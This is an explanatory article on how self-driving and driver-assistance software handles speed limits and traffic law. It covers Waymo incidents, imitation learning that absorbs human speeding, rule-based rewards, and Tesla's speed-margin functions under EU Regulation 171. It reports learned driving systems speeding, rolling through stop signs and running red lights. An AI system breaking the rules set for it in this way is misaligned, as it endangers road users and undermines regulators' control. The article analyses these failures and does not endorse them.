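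Koopman blames the way the software learns. According to Clubic's *Mais pourquoi les robotaxis de Waymo galèrent-ils autant sur l'autoroute ?*, he told The Verge that Waymo has had trouble with details such as a gap between two cones since it moved to end-to-end AI. Waymo says its design includes a separate legality check, but it cannot enforce a work-zone limit unless something has first identified the work zone.

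A correct speed limit can be too fast for ice or fog. A car braking at 0.6 g from 30 mph stops in about 15 metres, not counting reaction time. Ice may allow only 0.1 g, which increases the distance to 92 metres. To stop within the original 15 metres, the car would have to be travelling at 12 mph. A 30 mph cap doesn't make the car slow to that speed, so the planner needs a separate ceiling based on an estimate of the grip.

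This weakness was exposed on 20 April 2026, when an unoccupied Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected floodwater that it might not be able to cross, slowed down, and drove into it anyway. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that Waymo responded the same day by changing its maps and weather restrictions to keep cars away from places where fast roads might flood. Waymo was still developing a permanent fix when it filed the report in May.

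Even a low speed can be too fast, as a collision in January showed. A Waymo car near a primary school in Santa Monica braked from 17 mph and hit a child at 6 mph. Waymo said that a human driver would probably have hit the child at about 14 mph. In *Recent accident just shows that Waymo vehicles drive too aggressively*, a letter to the Los Angeles Times, the retired accident reconstructionist Debes (2026) replied that neither a human nor a robot should have been going that fast there. He calculated that from 16 mph the car would probably have barely managed to stop in the 15.5 feet it had.

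His figure is about right. Braking that slows a car from 17 to 6 mph would slow one from 16 mph to under 2 mph over the same distance. Debes proposed a limit of 10 mph for passing stopped cars, and the same braking would stop a car from that speed in about 6 feet. He did not accuse the car of breaking the speed limit, and his proposal would add a further cap that applies when a car passes stopped cars.

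### Turning traffic law into machine-readable rules

Besides the posted limit, traffic law has provisions about roadworks, fog or school buses that can restrict a car's speed, and these differ between countries. Engineers have usually translated such provisions by hand into formal logic that a computer can check. This work is slow and has to be redone when the law changes. Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to automate it in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* with a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots.

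Language models tend to retrieve the wrong law. For example, a model asked about a work zone may retrieve the general speed-limit provisions and miss the lower limit that applies there. Jian and colleagues therefore built a tree of 227 tags for describing traffic scenes, such as "T-intersection", and split five Chinese legal documents into 310 provisions that each cover one situation. For each tag, they trained a short string of numbers that helps the model judge whether a provision concerns that tag.

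A provision then applies when the scene's tags include all of the provision's tags (K ⊆ Q, where K is the provision's set of tags and Q is the scene's). For example, a provision tagged "freeway" and "work zone" applies to a freeway work zone at night. Finally, the model converts the provisions that apply into lists of what the car must and must not do, using wording such as "should" and "not allowed" to tell the two apart.

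Jian and colleagues used F1 to measure how well each model matched provisions to tags. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and falls when the model includes wrong tags or misses right ones. Their method scored 0.80, and the best alternative 0.51. The untrained model found 96% of the correct tags, but only 19% of the tags it chose were correct. It tended to attach "intersection" to any provision that mentioned traffic lights.

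They then tested the whole process on 896 combinations of tags drawn from 5,897 recorded Chinese traffic scenes, comparing its output with requirements they had derived by hand. It scored 0.73 on things the car must do and 0.77 on things it must not do, roughly double the best alternative's scores of 0.36 and 0.39. The gains of 36.9% and 38.2% reported in the abstract are differences in percentage points.

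These scores measure how closely the wording matches the hand-written version, not how often a car would drive legally. They are also too low for a fixed rule that nobody reviews, since one wrong requirement could make every car in a fleet drive at the wrong speed. The method could still save lawyers and engineers much of the work of writing a first draft, but it depends on the car's perception. If the sensors miss the cones, the scene lacks the "work zone" tag, K ⊆ Q fails, and the software does not retrieve the lower limit. Waymo's cars had much the same problem without any language model.

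Jian and colleagues attached their derived requirements to maps of more than 1,500 km of road in nine robotaxi regions of the United States and China. They also installed a monitor in 20 automated cars at a Chinese driving competition, where the cars drove on real roads among simulated vehicles. The monitor detected that 85% of the cars crossed lane markings illegally and more than half failed to give way properly to road users with priority, such as emergency vehicles. Speeding was not among the main failings. The organisers had designed the 15 scenarios to provoke violations, so these rates do not describe ordinary driving.

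### Waymo's policy and its exceptions

Waymo's robotaxis are the best-known cars in service that treat the speed limit as a nearly fixed rule. Waymo (2023) describes its software as "designed to follow applicable speed limits". The cars are allowed to exceed the limit slightly when changing lanes, and Sherwood News reports that they drive below the posted limit in construction areas.

A Waymo spokesperson told CNBC that the company's cars may go "a few miles over the limit for safety purposes in extraordinary circumstances" on freeways, as quoted in eWeek's *Waymo Becomes First to Offer Fully Driverless Freeway Rides in the US* (2025). The only figure Waymo seems to have offered is its example of 68 mph in a 65 mph zone. The policy could change as the technology evolves, according to FOX 11's *Driverless Waymo taxis begin operating on Los Angeles freeways*.

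Waymo's statement gives no examples of "extraordinary" circumstances, and the word could cover a great deal. When Waymo opened its freeway service, it showed reporters videos of its cars handling "extraordinary" circumstances in tests, according to Axios' *Waymo to begin offering freeway rides in self-driving cars* (2025). One was hydroplaning, in which a film of water lifts the tyres off the road. A driver should slow down for that, so it does not explain when a car would need to speed up. Escaping a lorry drifting into the car's lane would be a more plausible reason.

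The statement also does not specify how far or for how long a car may exceed the limit. Waymo does not appear to have published how often its cars use the exception, how they resolve a conflict between the map and a sign, or whether remote support can raise the cap. It has also not explained whether the limit is a constraint with programmed exceptions or a heavily weighted penalty term.

The cars' reported behaviour does not show whether the speed limit is a fixed rule or a heavily weighted cost. According to Streetsblog SF, Waymo's cars now stand out from the traffic mainly because they follow the speed limit, and a passenger who tried the Los Angeles freeway service told FOX 11 that he wished they could go faster. This rules out a lightly weighted cost term like the one that settled at 67 mph, because such a car would speed whenever the traffic did. But a weight of 99 would produce 65.1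 mph, which an observer could not distinguish from a fixed limit. A regulator would have to see the code, or test the car among much faster traffic, to tell the two apart.

For now, the freeway exception affects no passengers. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that Waymo still tests on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel. Before California lets the driverless cars back on freeways, its Department of Motor Vehicles wants proof that they can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

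## What a car learns from drivers who speed

A speed limit is easy to write as a fixed rule because the law sets a number, but much of driving has no such number. Nobody can list every way a bin, a fallen cone or a badly parked van might block a street, and a planner built only from hand-written rules may stop in front of an obstacle its programmers did not foresee. Companies therefore train planners on recordings of people driving, which show how drivers handle situations for which nobody wrote a rule but also contain a great deal of speeding.

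Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, describes how the company came to adopt this approach. According to a retelling by Teslarati, a news site that covers Tesla, engineers demonstrated a learned planner on a road strewn with bins and debris, where the car had to break some rules to get through. In August 2023, Musk livestreamed a drive around Palo Alto in a car running an unreleased version. *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive* (Kothari, 2023) reports his claim that the previous version had over 300,000 lines of C++ code and the new one had almost none of it. The new version had no code describing roundabouts, yet the car waited at one for two others to pass and then drove on. Later it almost ran a red light, and Musk had to intervene.

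A planner trained on recordings of human driving can learn to cross a lane line to get past a bin. It can also learn to drive at 75 mph in a 65 mph zone, because ordinary training does not distinguish useful rule-breaking from routine rule-breaking.

### From a recording to a driving policy

Imitation learning trains a system to reproduce what human drivers did in recorded situations. As a person drives, the car stores its camera images, speed and route, along with how the driver uses the wheel and pedals at each moment. Engineers then pair each situation with the driver's action in it.

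A neural network then receives each situation and outputs an action of its own. A formula called a loss function measures how far that action is from the driver's. A common choice is the squared error:

L(θ) = (1/T) Σ ‖â_t − a_t‖²

θ stands for the network's weights, its adjustable numbers, and T is the number of examples. In example t, the driver's action is a_t and the network's is â_t. A computer changes the weights slightly in whichever direction reduces L, and repeats this until L stops falling. Engineers then test the network on recordings they kept out of training. The result is a policy, a function that gives an action for any situation, including situations that no driver in the recordings faced.

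The speed limit does not appear in this formula. If a driver did 75 mph in a 65 zone, a network that outputs 65 has an error of 10 mph, and training reduces that error. Traffic law affects the policy only to the extent that the recorded drivers obeyed it. Tesla's *Article 39*, a safety submission to European regulators, calls the company's learned driving incompatible with rules-based regulation and counts traffic rules among the "natural emergent properties" of imitating good drivers. This is plausible for rules that almost everyone keeps, such as driving on the correct side of the road, but much less plausible for speed limits.

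### A speed that nobody drove

Suppose that on a freeway with a 65 mph limit, 53% of the recorded drivers do 65 and 47% do 75, in situations that look the same to the network. The split is invented, though Waymo's counts on city streets found nearly as many people speeding, mostly by smaller margins. If the network outputs a speed v, its average squared error is

E(v) = 0.53(v − 65)² + 0.47(v − 75)²

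The error is lowest at the mean of the recorded speeds, 0.53 × 65 + 0.47 × 75 = 69.7 mph. The error at that speed is 24.9, compared with 47 at 65 mph and 53 at 75 mph. The car therefore exceeds the limit by 4.7 mph, although most of the drivers obeyed it, and travels at a speed that none of them chose.

The speed the car learns depends on the loss function. Training on the absolute error, |v − 65| or |v − 75|, leads to the median, which is 65 mph because slightly more than half of the drivers obey the limit. If four drivers in every hundred switched from 65 to 75 mph, the median would jump to 75 mph.

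A network can also output a probability for each speed instead of a single number. If the software samples from those probabilities at the start of each journey, the car drives at 75 mph on 47% of its journeys. If it always picks the most probable speed, the car drives at 65 mph. So the same recordings can produce a car that obeys the limit, one that slightly exceeds it or one that often speeds by 10 mph, depending on a technical choice that engineers may make without thinking about the law.

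Real recordings also show how fast the surrounding cars were going. If the drivers doing 75 were mostly among others doing 75, the network can learn to drive at 65 in slow traffic and 75 in fast traffic. It would match the traffic even though no programmer decided that it should.

### Inferring rules from behaviour

Some researchers use recordings of people driving to learn the rules that drivers follow, including many unwritten ones that programmers find hard to specify, such as how much room to leave or when to hesitate. *DRIVE* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives every small change in a car's position and motion a score φ, and assumes that people make a change with a probability proportional to e^(−φ). The rarer a change is in the recordings, the higher its score. A planner then looks for a trajectory on which φ never exceeds a threshold ε, which Geng and colleagues set at 0.05.

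The system learned from drone recordings of traffic at intersections. In tests at intersections, on a highway and at a roundabout, the planner broke the learned rules no more than 0.08% of the time. This shows that the car moved like the recorded drivers, but it doesn't show whether the car drove legally.

On the freeway where 47% of drivers speed, the method could infer a strange rule. Suppose φ depends only on speed and has a quadratic shape, one of the forms that the paper discusses. The best fit to the drivers is then

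φ(v) = (v − 69.7)² / (2 × 24.9)

where 24.9 is the variance of their speeds. This cost stays below 0.05 only between 68.1 and 71.3 mph. The inferred rule would forbid 65 mph, which is both the legal limit and the most common speed. Engineers could raise ε to 0.44 to let the car do 65, but it could then also do 74. A more flexible φ might recognise 65 and 75 as separate habits, but it would still treat speeding as normal.

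Geng and colleagues avoided most of this problem by setting a maximum speed of 13.9 metres per second (50 km/h) by hand, outside the learned rule. That division seems sensible, since the law sets a speed limit but not how long to hesitate at a junction. In their results, the planner still violated the speed cap or the equations of motion in 3% to 6% of cases, although both were supposed to be absolute.

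### Stop signs

Many American drivers slow to walking pace at stop signs instead of stopping. Tesla's software has copied this habit, both by design and by learning from drivers.

In October 2020, Tesla introduced a function that broke a traffic rule by design. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which Tesla filed, describes this "rolling stop" function, which let cars pass through an all-way-stop intersection at up to 5.6 mph. It worked only if the driver had enabled it, every road into the intersection had a limit of 30 mph or less, and the software had enough visibility and detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Otherwise, the car stopped completely.

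Tesla met NHTSA to discuss the function on 10 and 19 January 2022, and decided on 20 January to disable it in all 53,822 affected vehicles. Tesla knew of no crashes that the function had caused. Its notice to owners, *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta “Rolling Stop” Functionality*, sets out the same conditions.

In Musk's livestream, a car using learned driving slowed down at one intersection and drove over the painted stop line without halting. According to Tesmanian's *Elon Musk Shows Tesla FSD Beta V12 Live Test Drive on X*, Musk said no line of code told the car to stop at a stop sign. Kothari reports that Ashok Elluswamy, who led Tesla's driving-software team, said only 0.5% of people actually stop at stop signs.

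Notebookcheck's *Elon Musk takes FSD Beta V12 on 45-minute rush hour demo* reports that Musk first put the figure at 5% and his colleague corrected him. It also describes the 0.5% differently, as the share of drivers who come to a complete stop at every stop sign. That share would exclude a driver who stops at 19 signs out of 20, so the figure may exaggerate how rarely people stop.

Musk said that Tesla had artificially trained the system to obey stop signs because regulators insisted. That training was evidently not enough for the intersection in the livestream. NHTSA's staff could read the conditions of the 2020 rolling-stop function, and Tesla could switch it off in a single update, but the learned habit has no written conditions and no switch. Whether the car rolls through a stop sign only when nobody is around depends on what drivers did in the recordings.

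Hand-written code can also unintentionally make a car break the law. Fortune (2023) reported that Tesla recalled 362,758 vehicles in February 2023, before it released its learned planner, because Full Self-Driving made errors around intersections and did not always follow speed limits.

Imitation does not explain every offence by a learned system. In 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation into incidents in which Teslas drove through red lights with Full Self-Driving engaged, including four crashes in which people reported injuries. At least some of the cars had apparently stopped completely, then driven into the intersection while the light was still red. Human drivers rarely do that, so the cars probably did not learn it from them.

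### Removing the violations

The most obvious remedy is to train only on good driving. Greenspun (2023) quotes Isaacson's account of how Tesla selected its data. By early 2023 the company had analysed 10 million frames of video from customers' cars. Staff graded the clips, and Musk told them to look for what "a five-star Uber driver would do". The Tesla engineer Dhaval Shroff said the company used human driving only when the person had handled the situation well.

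This standard should remove reckless driving, but it may leave a lot of speeding. An Uber passenger may well give five stars to a driver who goes 70 mph in a 65 mph zone, because the ride is smooth and arrives early.

A stricter filter would delete every clip in which the driver exceeded the limit. The network in the freeway example would learn to drive at 65 mph, but it would lose 47% of its data, and it would lose more of some kinds of driving than others. If 30% of the clips come from the left lane and 80% of those show speeding, filtering would cut the left lane's share to 11%, leaving the network with far fewer examples of driving in the fastest lane.

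The loss would be worse for stop signs. If only 0.5% of stops are complete, a million recorded stops would leave 5,000 usable ones. The filter also needs the correct speed limit for every clip. If the map lists 45 mph for a road where the limit is 35, the filter keeps clips of drivers going 10 mph over the limit.

### Adding lawful examples

Engineers can also keep the data they have and add examples of lawful driving. In *TrafficSignBench*, Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues (2026) tested this in a simulator. They programmed the rules for 34 traffic signs, wrote an automatic check for each, and placed the signs on real street layouts from Moscow. They used these layouts to generate 29,000 driving scenarios of 29 types and reserved 5,800 for testing.

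Each scenario required a planner to respond to the sign. In the speed tests, for example, the posted limit differed from the car's usual speed. A planner passed a scenario only if it obeyed the sign and reached its destination.

The eight standard planners passed between 2.9% and 9.0% of scenarios, averaged over the 29 types. One of them reached its destination 74% of the time and still had the lowest overall score, so a planner can do well on the usual benchmarks while often breaking the law. But these results do not show how often learned cars speed on real roads. The standard planners received no explicit information about the rules, and hand-written car-following programs also failed most of the speed tests.

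To produce lawful examples, Smirnova and colleagues added hand-written overrides, such as braking hard before a stop line, to each of the eight planners. They ran these versions through the training scenarios and kept up to two of the best successful trajectories from each. They used the resulting 36,828 examples to retrain PlanT-2, a planner that had originally learned by imitation. Its overall score rose from 5.9% to 72.3%, and its score on the speed scenarios from 29.8% to 96.2%.

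The retrained planner broke the rule in 3.4% of test runs. In another 24.7%, it obeyed the sign but never reached its destination. The planner received information about which signs were present from the simulator, so the results leave out errors in reading them. The method also weakens the main attraction of learning, because the researchers had to write every rule by hand before they could generate examples of a car obeying it.

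### Giving the network a target speed

Another approach keeps the speeding drivers in the data but adds the driver's chosen speed to each training clip as an extra input. The network in the freeway example would learn that an input of 65 goes with driving at 65, and an input of 75 with driving at 75. It can still learn from the fast drivers how to steer, change lanes and keep its distance. On the road, the software always supplies 65.

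Giving the network the posted limit instead would not help in this example, because every driver had the same limit of 65. The network still could not tell the obedient drivers from the others and would settle at 69.7. The posted limit is useful as an input only if the drivers in the data respond to it.

Smirnova and colleagues retrained PlanT-2 using both the number on the sign and examples of cars obeying it. The retrained planner obeyed the sign in 98.8% of 80 speed tests, but in only 18.8% when they hid the signs' identities. It had therefore learned to use the sign rather than simply to drive more slowly everywhere.

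A target speed may require driving that the recordings do not contain. If every recorded driver in the left lane did 75, the network has no example of holding 65 there while faster cars approach from behind. Someone can also set the target above the limit, and the same software will then do 75 in a 65 zone.

### Rewarding compliance

In reinforcement learning, a system tries different actions and a formula rewards the better ones. This teaches a car to follow traffic law only if the formula includes the law. Two of the standard planners in the TrafficSignBench tests used reinforcement learning, one of them with rewards for completing its route. They passed 17.0% and 10.2% of the speed scenarios, fewer than PlanT-2 did before its retraining.

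In *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026) put parts of the Highway Code, Britain's official guide for road users, into the reward. They first trained a network to imitate about 20,000 examples from a simulator. A scripted program did the driving in these examples, so the study tests how a network copies an imperfect driver, but not how it copies human speeding.

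They then turned three pieces of the Code into logical rules, covering safe speed, following distance and giving way to pedestrians and cyclists. The safe speed was the lowest of four ceilings, set by the road layout, nearby road users, weather and visibility. For each recorded situation, the computer sampled four possible actions and estimated the car's motion a moment later. It then scored each action a with

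R = S + 0.05f − ‖a − a*‖²

where S is the average score over the rules that apply (+1 for a rule kept and −1 for a rule broken), f is the fraction of them kept, and a* is what the scripted driver did. Training shifted the network towards actions that scored above the average of the four.

If only one rule applies, keeping it instead of breaking it adds 2.05 to the reward. The throttle ranges from 0 to 1, so departing from the scripted driver's throttle lowers the reward by at most 1, and slowing down always raises the total if it keeps the rule. If three rules apply, keeping one more adds only 0.68, which is less than the 1 lost by fully releasing the throttle when the scripted driver has it fully open. During training, the law is therefore a penalty term that matching the scripted driver can outweigh. Once training ends, nothing stops the network from breaking a rule.

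After imitation alone, the network kept to the safe speed in 100% of cases in clear weather and on wet roads, but in 43.6% of cases on icy roads. Adding rule rewards raised the icy-road figure to 100%. Compliance with the rule on giving way to pedestrians rose from zero to between 86% and 100%, depending on the version of the training. Compliance on following distance rose by only 2 to 4 percentage points, from a starting level of 75% to 87%. Dagda and colleagues attribute the small improvement to the fact that the required gap keeps changing as other vehicles move.

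The figure for icy roads may include roads that were only wet, because the researchers list only clear and rainy weather in their training data and a separate AI model judged the road surface from the images. The calculation of the car's motion also ignored tyre slip. A score of 100% means that the car stayed below a set speed, which does not prove that it could have stopped on ice.

It is also unclear how much the speed reward contributed. When Dagda and colleagues left the safe-speed rule out of the formula and trained the network again, it broke that rule in 0.2% of cases, compared with 0.1% with the rule included. Most of the improvement may have come from the additional training and the rewards for other rules, which also favour slowing down. The network still had much to improve after the first stage, when its throttle was off by an average of 47%.

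More braking seems to be one drawback of better compliance. While going straight, the version with the best compliance braked in 38.7% of its decisions, compared with about 30% for the other two, and accelerated in 4%, compared with about 10%. The researchers tested the network only on stored images, so no driver behind had to react to the braking.

### Checking the plan afterwards

Engineers can also leave the network unchanged and add a filter that rejects unlawful plans before the car carries them out, as Waymo's separate checking layer does. This approach depends on the network producing at least one lawful plan. If the network in the freeway example samples four plans, all four are for 75 mph about 5% of the time. With ten plans, this happens about once in 1,900 attempts. But if 99% of the recorded drivers had been speeding, all ten plans would break the limit 90% of the time. A network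 trained on squared error produces a single plan at 69.7 mph, which the filter would reject every time.

The software could instead reduce the speed in the plan to 65 mph, but the car would then reach each planned position late. Suppose the network plans a four-second merge into a gap between two cars doing 75 mph. At 65 mph, the car would end up 18 metres behind its planned position in the gap. The software would have to plan the merge again at the lower speed or keep the car in its lane.

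Smirnova and colleagues tested the planner PlanT-2 with hand-written overrides that corrected its actions, and also after retraining. It passed 98.0% of the speed scenarios with the overrides and 96.2% after retraining. But across all the scenarios, it crashed in 28.5% of runs with the overrides and 12.0% after retraining. The overrides made the car obey the signs, but the network still planned the rest of its driving as if the signs were not there.

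## Speed margins set by the driver or by surrounding traffic

A car can learn to speed from human drivers, but a company can also deliberately let its software exceed the detected limit. Tesla has done this in three ways in its supervised system. The driver can set a margin above the limit, the software can raise the car's maximum speed to suit the surrounding traffic, and in the United States the driver can choose a driving style with its own speed.

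### From Speed Offset to Mad Max

Tesla calls the driver's margin Speed Offset. It is a percentage p, which turns the detected limit into the car's maximum speed:

v_max = v_detected × (1 + p)

Until November 2026, European drivers could set their cars to exceed the speed limit by up to 50%, which allowed a maximum of 45 km/h in a 30 km/h zone and 150 km/h where the limit was 100 km/h. The same percentage applies on every road, so a driver who chooses 20% to do 60 km/h in a 50 km/h zone also allows the car to do 120 km/h where the limit is 100 km/h.

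The margin also enlarges any error in the detected limit. If the software mistakes a 30 km/h street for a 50 km/h street, a 10% margin lets the car drive at 55 km/h, which is 83% over the real limit.

Contextual Max Speed doesn't require the driver to set a number. Auto.cz's *Tesla FSD znovu naráží na rychlostní limity* reports that it adjusts the maximum speed according to visual cues around the car, which can include the speed of other vehicles. If the detected limit is 50 and everyone is driving at 60, the maximum can rise towards 60. In the simple planner described earlier, both functions would raise v_limit without changing the ceilings for bends, visibility and the gap ahead.

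American drivers using Tesla's FSD choose among five profiles called Sloth, Chill, Standard, Hurry and Mad Max. Sloth drives below the limit, according to Electrek, a news site about electric cars. Mad Max reportedly goes as fast as 85 mph while weaving between lanes. In *Tesla’s FSD no longer lets drivers set their own speed*, the columnist Magid writes that he decided not to try Mad Max, and that two of the other profiles also made him worry about danger and tickets.

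American drivers also used to have a margin setting. The best-supported date for its removal is October 2025. Electrek's writer, who had used and liked the setting, reports that it disappeared that month with version 14 of the software, which introduced the profiles. Magid was already complaining about the loss when Mad Max was new, and Infobae's *Estados Unidos investiga si los robotaxis de Tesla superan el límite* (2026) also dates Mad Max's launch to October 2025. SlashGear dates the removal to July 2026, but it may have been describing a later update.

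The change took away a kind of control that matters because the police will hold drivers responsible for the car's speed under either setting. A driver who sets a 10% margin knows how far above the detected limit the car may go, while one who selects Hurry has to watch the speedometer to find out what the setting means on a given road.

### What UN Regulation 171 allows

In the United States, a system that steers and controls speed under a driver's supervision needs no approval before drivers use it. In Europe, the manufacturer must first get type approval, which is official permission to sell the system after checks against technical regulations. The regulation for these systems is UN Regulation 171.

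Under the text published by EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the software must try to determine the speed limit for the car's lane, display it continuously and keep the car below a "current maximum speed". This maximum can be either the limit the software has determined or a speed the driver has set.

The driver may set a speed above the limit, but the car must then show a warning. When the car reaches a lower limit, its maximum speed must drop to that limit automatically. For example, if a driver sets 110 km/h on a road with a limit of 100 and then enters a 70 zone, the maximum falls to 70, and the driver has to act again to speed there. Paragraph 5.3.7.4.9 forbids systems that let the driver set a default offset above the limit. With a default offset of 10%, the maximum would fall only to 77, and the car could speed in the new zone without the driver doing anything.

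The regulation was a compromise. When a UN working group discussed speed in September 2023, the carmakers' federation OICA wanted to leave the choice of speed to the driver, because software can misread a limit and a different speed may suit the traffic flow better. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group based in Brussels, wanted the software to enforce the detected limit but let the driver override it with the accelerator pedal.

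A researcher from the European Commission told the group that roads where speeds vary widely have more crashes, and that managing every vehicle's speed works better than managing only a few. GlobalAutoRegs' *Assessment of speed variance* (2023) records that the group adopted the option he favoured, which seems to have been the more permissive of two, with support from France, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom. The final text lets drivers choose to speed but does not let them give the car a standing instruction to do so.

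Contextual Max Speed does not fit the text either, because the speed of other traffic is neither a limit nor a speed set by the driver. Tesla asked for an exemption. It could cite another paragraph, under which a system should avoid disrupting traffic by adapting to surrounding vehicles in a "safety-oriented way", but that general aim is a weak basis for overriding a specific rule on maximum speed.

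### The Dutch approval

Tesla requested five exemptions from Regulation 171. Four cover manoeuvres the car starts by itself, when it must tell the driver to hold the wheel, and sideways acceleration. Exemption Request 5 would let the system adjust its maximum speed "in certain cases" to suit the surrounding traffic, even above the detected speed limit.

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, granted a provisional approval on 10 April 2026 after 18 months of testing. It used Article 39 of the EU's type-approval law, which covers new technology that existing rules do not allow. Other member states may recognise such an approval on their own roads, but approval for the whole EU requires a vote by national representatives in the Technical Committee – Motor Vehicles.

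The vote also affects other carmakers. ETSC's letter to the Commission, *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* (2026), points out that once the Commission authorises an exempted technology, Article 40 requires it to start adapting the general rules to match. ETSC objected to such a big decision being made in private and asked for a public debate first.

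On the same day, 30 April, the Swedish Transport Administration wrote to the committee recommending a vote against Tesla's system unless the company removed the system's ability to exceed speed limits. The letter, which Reuters obtained through a freedom of information request, warned that letting automated systems "systematically exceed legal speed limits" could undermine both the law and the expected safety benefits of automation. A separate body, the Swedish Transport Agency, casts Sweden's vote and was still assessing the matter in June, according to TimesLIVE's *Sweden may oppose Tesla’s supervised self-driving tech in Europe over speeding concerns* (2026).

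Other countries accepted the speed functions because a person remains in charge. An Estonian official told Reuters that speeding was a concern, but Estonia had approved the system because the driver keeps ultimate responsibility. Denmark's road authority gave a similar answer. InsideEVs reports that Tesla takes the same position on Speed Offset, saying that the human driver controls the vehicle and can take over at any time.

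This settles who gets the ticket, but it does not slow the car. It also relies on the driver paying attention. ETSC's letter cites a March 2026 finding by the US National Transportation Safety Board that drivers' overreliance on assisted driving contributed to two fatal crashes. A driver who has set a margin has also chosen to let the car speed, and so has little reason to correct it.

### The margin falls to 10%

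In a position paper released on 29 September and announced in *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026), ETSC argued that Speed Offset is exactly what paragraph 5.3.7.4.9 forbids and that the Dutch exemptions do not cover it. Mannes reports in *Un groupe de sécurité exhorte l'UE à rejeter le système FSD* that, according to ETSC, Tesla never asked for an exemption for the margin. Tesla's own list of five requests supports this claim, since none of them mentions a margin set by the driver.

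ETSC was more careful about Contextual Max Speed. It accepted that software may use a road's layout or markings to work out the limit, and it did not claim the same clear breach of Regulation 171. It objected to inferring the limit from the speed of other cars, because their drivers may be speeding. In a statement carried by Europa Press' *Grupo de seguridad de la UE pide retrasar la votación* (2026), ETSC warned that approving either function would give every manufacturer a model for ignoring speed limits. Article 40 makes this a practical concern.

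Elon Musk has said that delaying approval of Tesla's driver assistance system "will cost lives", but experts who examined Tesla's method for Reuters said the company's study provides no evidence that the system saves lives, according to CNA's *Musk welcomes German backing for Tesla driver assistance tech*. Tesla concedes in its submission that its fleet-wide comparisons do not control for weather, time of day or congestion, any of which may affect when drivers switch the system on.

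RDW's own figures are also inconclusive. In June, it said that nearly 40,000 Teslas had covered about 24 million kilometres on Dutch roads without relevant incidents. Roads in north-western Europe have roughly four or five deaths per billion vehicle-kilometres, so ordinary drivers would be expected to cause about 0.1 deaths over that distance.

Germany's transport minister, Steffen Bilger, said on 6 October that he would support EU approval with a speeding margin of up to 10%, and that Tesla had offered to rename the system. The ministry's reason for the margin was that "minor speeding can contribute to a more even and fluid traffic", as quoted in TechRadar's *Germany could force Tesla to ditch its misleading ‘Full Self Driving’ name*.

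That argument is about traffic flow, not safety. Driving at 110 instead of 100 km/h saves 33 seconds over ten kilometres. If all traffic sped up by 10%, fatal crashes would rise by about 40%, according to the Dutch rule of thumb from the Power Model. Too few Teslas use the system to raise average speed by nearly that much, but a rule for every new car would eventually have a larger effect.

Tesla capped the margin above the speed limit at 10% in a software update that RDW confirmed in early November. The highest setting now gives 33 km/h in a 30 km/h zone and 110 km/h in a 100 km/h zone. The margin also resets to zero every time the car starts, which Tesla did not mention in any release notes, according to Lautier in *Tesla : fini le pilote automatique à 150 km/h*. The system is now called Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe but is still called Full Self-Driving in the United States.

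According to UA.News' *Tesla limits speeding for driver-assistance system in Europe*, RDW also said that other speed-related functions are now off by default, but did not specify which. Contextual Max Speed is the obvious candidate, though this is unconfirmed.

The reset addresses part of ETSC's objection, because drivers now have to choose the margin on each trip, which makes it less of a default. But during a trip the margin still carries over from one limit to the next, so a driver who selects 10% on the motorway will do 33 in the next 30 zone without touching anything. The UN rule seems meant to prevent this. Sweden still wants no margin.

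### The vote on 15 December

The committee met in June and October without voting, and the Commission moved its next meeting from 1 to 15 December. Mannes reports in *EU may vote on authorising Tesla assisted-driving system at Dec 15 meeting* that the draft agenda lists the Dutch request "with possible vote". The committee had still not voted as of 2 December, according to Grassi in *Le système de conduite assistée de Tesla en Europe devra attendre*.

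Approval needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. By late November, 12 countries had approved the system, according to Antena 3's *Sistemul Tesla care permite mașinilor să vireze, să frâneze și să accelereze*. Italy is the largest of them. Germany has not approved the system nationally but supports EU approval. Together, Germany and the 12 countries have a little under half of the EU's population. TechCentral.ie's *Tesla’s Christmas wish* reports that France will not authorise the system as it stands. If France votes against it, Tesla would need the support of both Spain and Poland, or of countries with a similar combined population.

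A country can recognise the Dutch approval without committing to vote for it. Estonia had recognised it in June but had not decided how to vote. France has been testing two of the cars since September, and its transport minister said the results should be ready before the vote, according to Fakti.bg's *EU postpones discussion on Tesla’s Autopilot*. If the committee rejects the request, the Dutch approval lapses after six months, and so do the national approvals based on it.

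### Tesla's 708 samples

Tesla's main evidence for Exemption Request 5 is Study 8, which compares its cars with other traffic. The company took 708 random samples from the cars its engineers drive in Europe. In every sample, the software had raised its maximum speed above the detected limit, the car was exceeding that limit, and at least one other vehicle was travelling in the same direction ahead of or behind it.

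Tesla then removed samples in which the car or the surrounding traffic was moving slower than 25 km/h, leaving 680. In 668 of these (98%), the car was going no faster than the median speed of the vehicles around it. In the other 12, it was going faster than the median but no faster than the fastest vehicle. Tesla concludes that the function corrects wrongly detected limits "without introducing excessive speeding behaviour".

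In the 708 samples, the car rarely drove faster than the traffic around it. The samples can't be used to estimate how often the car speeds, because Tesla selected only moments when it was already above the detected limit. Both comparisons are also with other vehicles, not with the limit, so a Tesla doing 70 in a 50 zone counts as a success if the car in front is also doing 70.

The study's method made a high score likely. If the only other vehicle detected is directly ahead in the same lane, a Tesla cannot go faster than it for long without hitting it. That vehicle's speed is both the median and the maximum, so the Tesla passes both comparisons just by keeping its distance. The study does not separate these cases from ones where a Tesla had a clear lane and set its own speed. It also leaves out roads with no other vehicle nearby and does not count the speeds of pedestrians and cyclists.

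The study also does not establish that the detected limits were wrong. If the software reads 50 km/h and the car drives at 65, the function has kept the car from needlessly holding up traffic if the true limit is 70, but the car is speeding by 15 km/h if the limit really is 50. Tesla would have to check each sample against the true limit to know which had happened. The study also contains no case where the detected limit was too high and the car needed to slow down.

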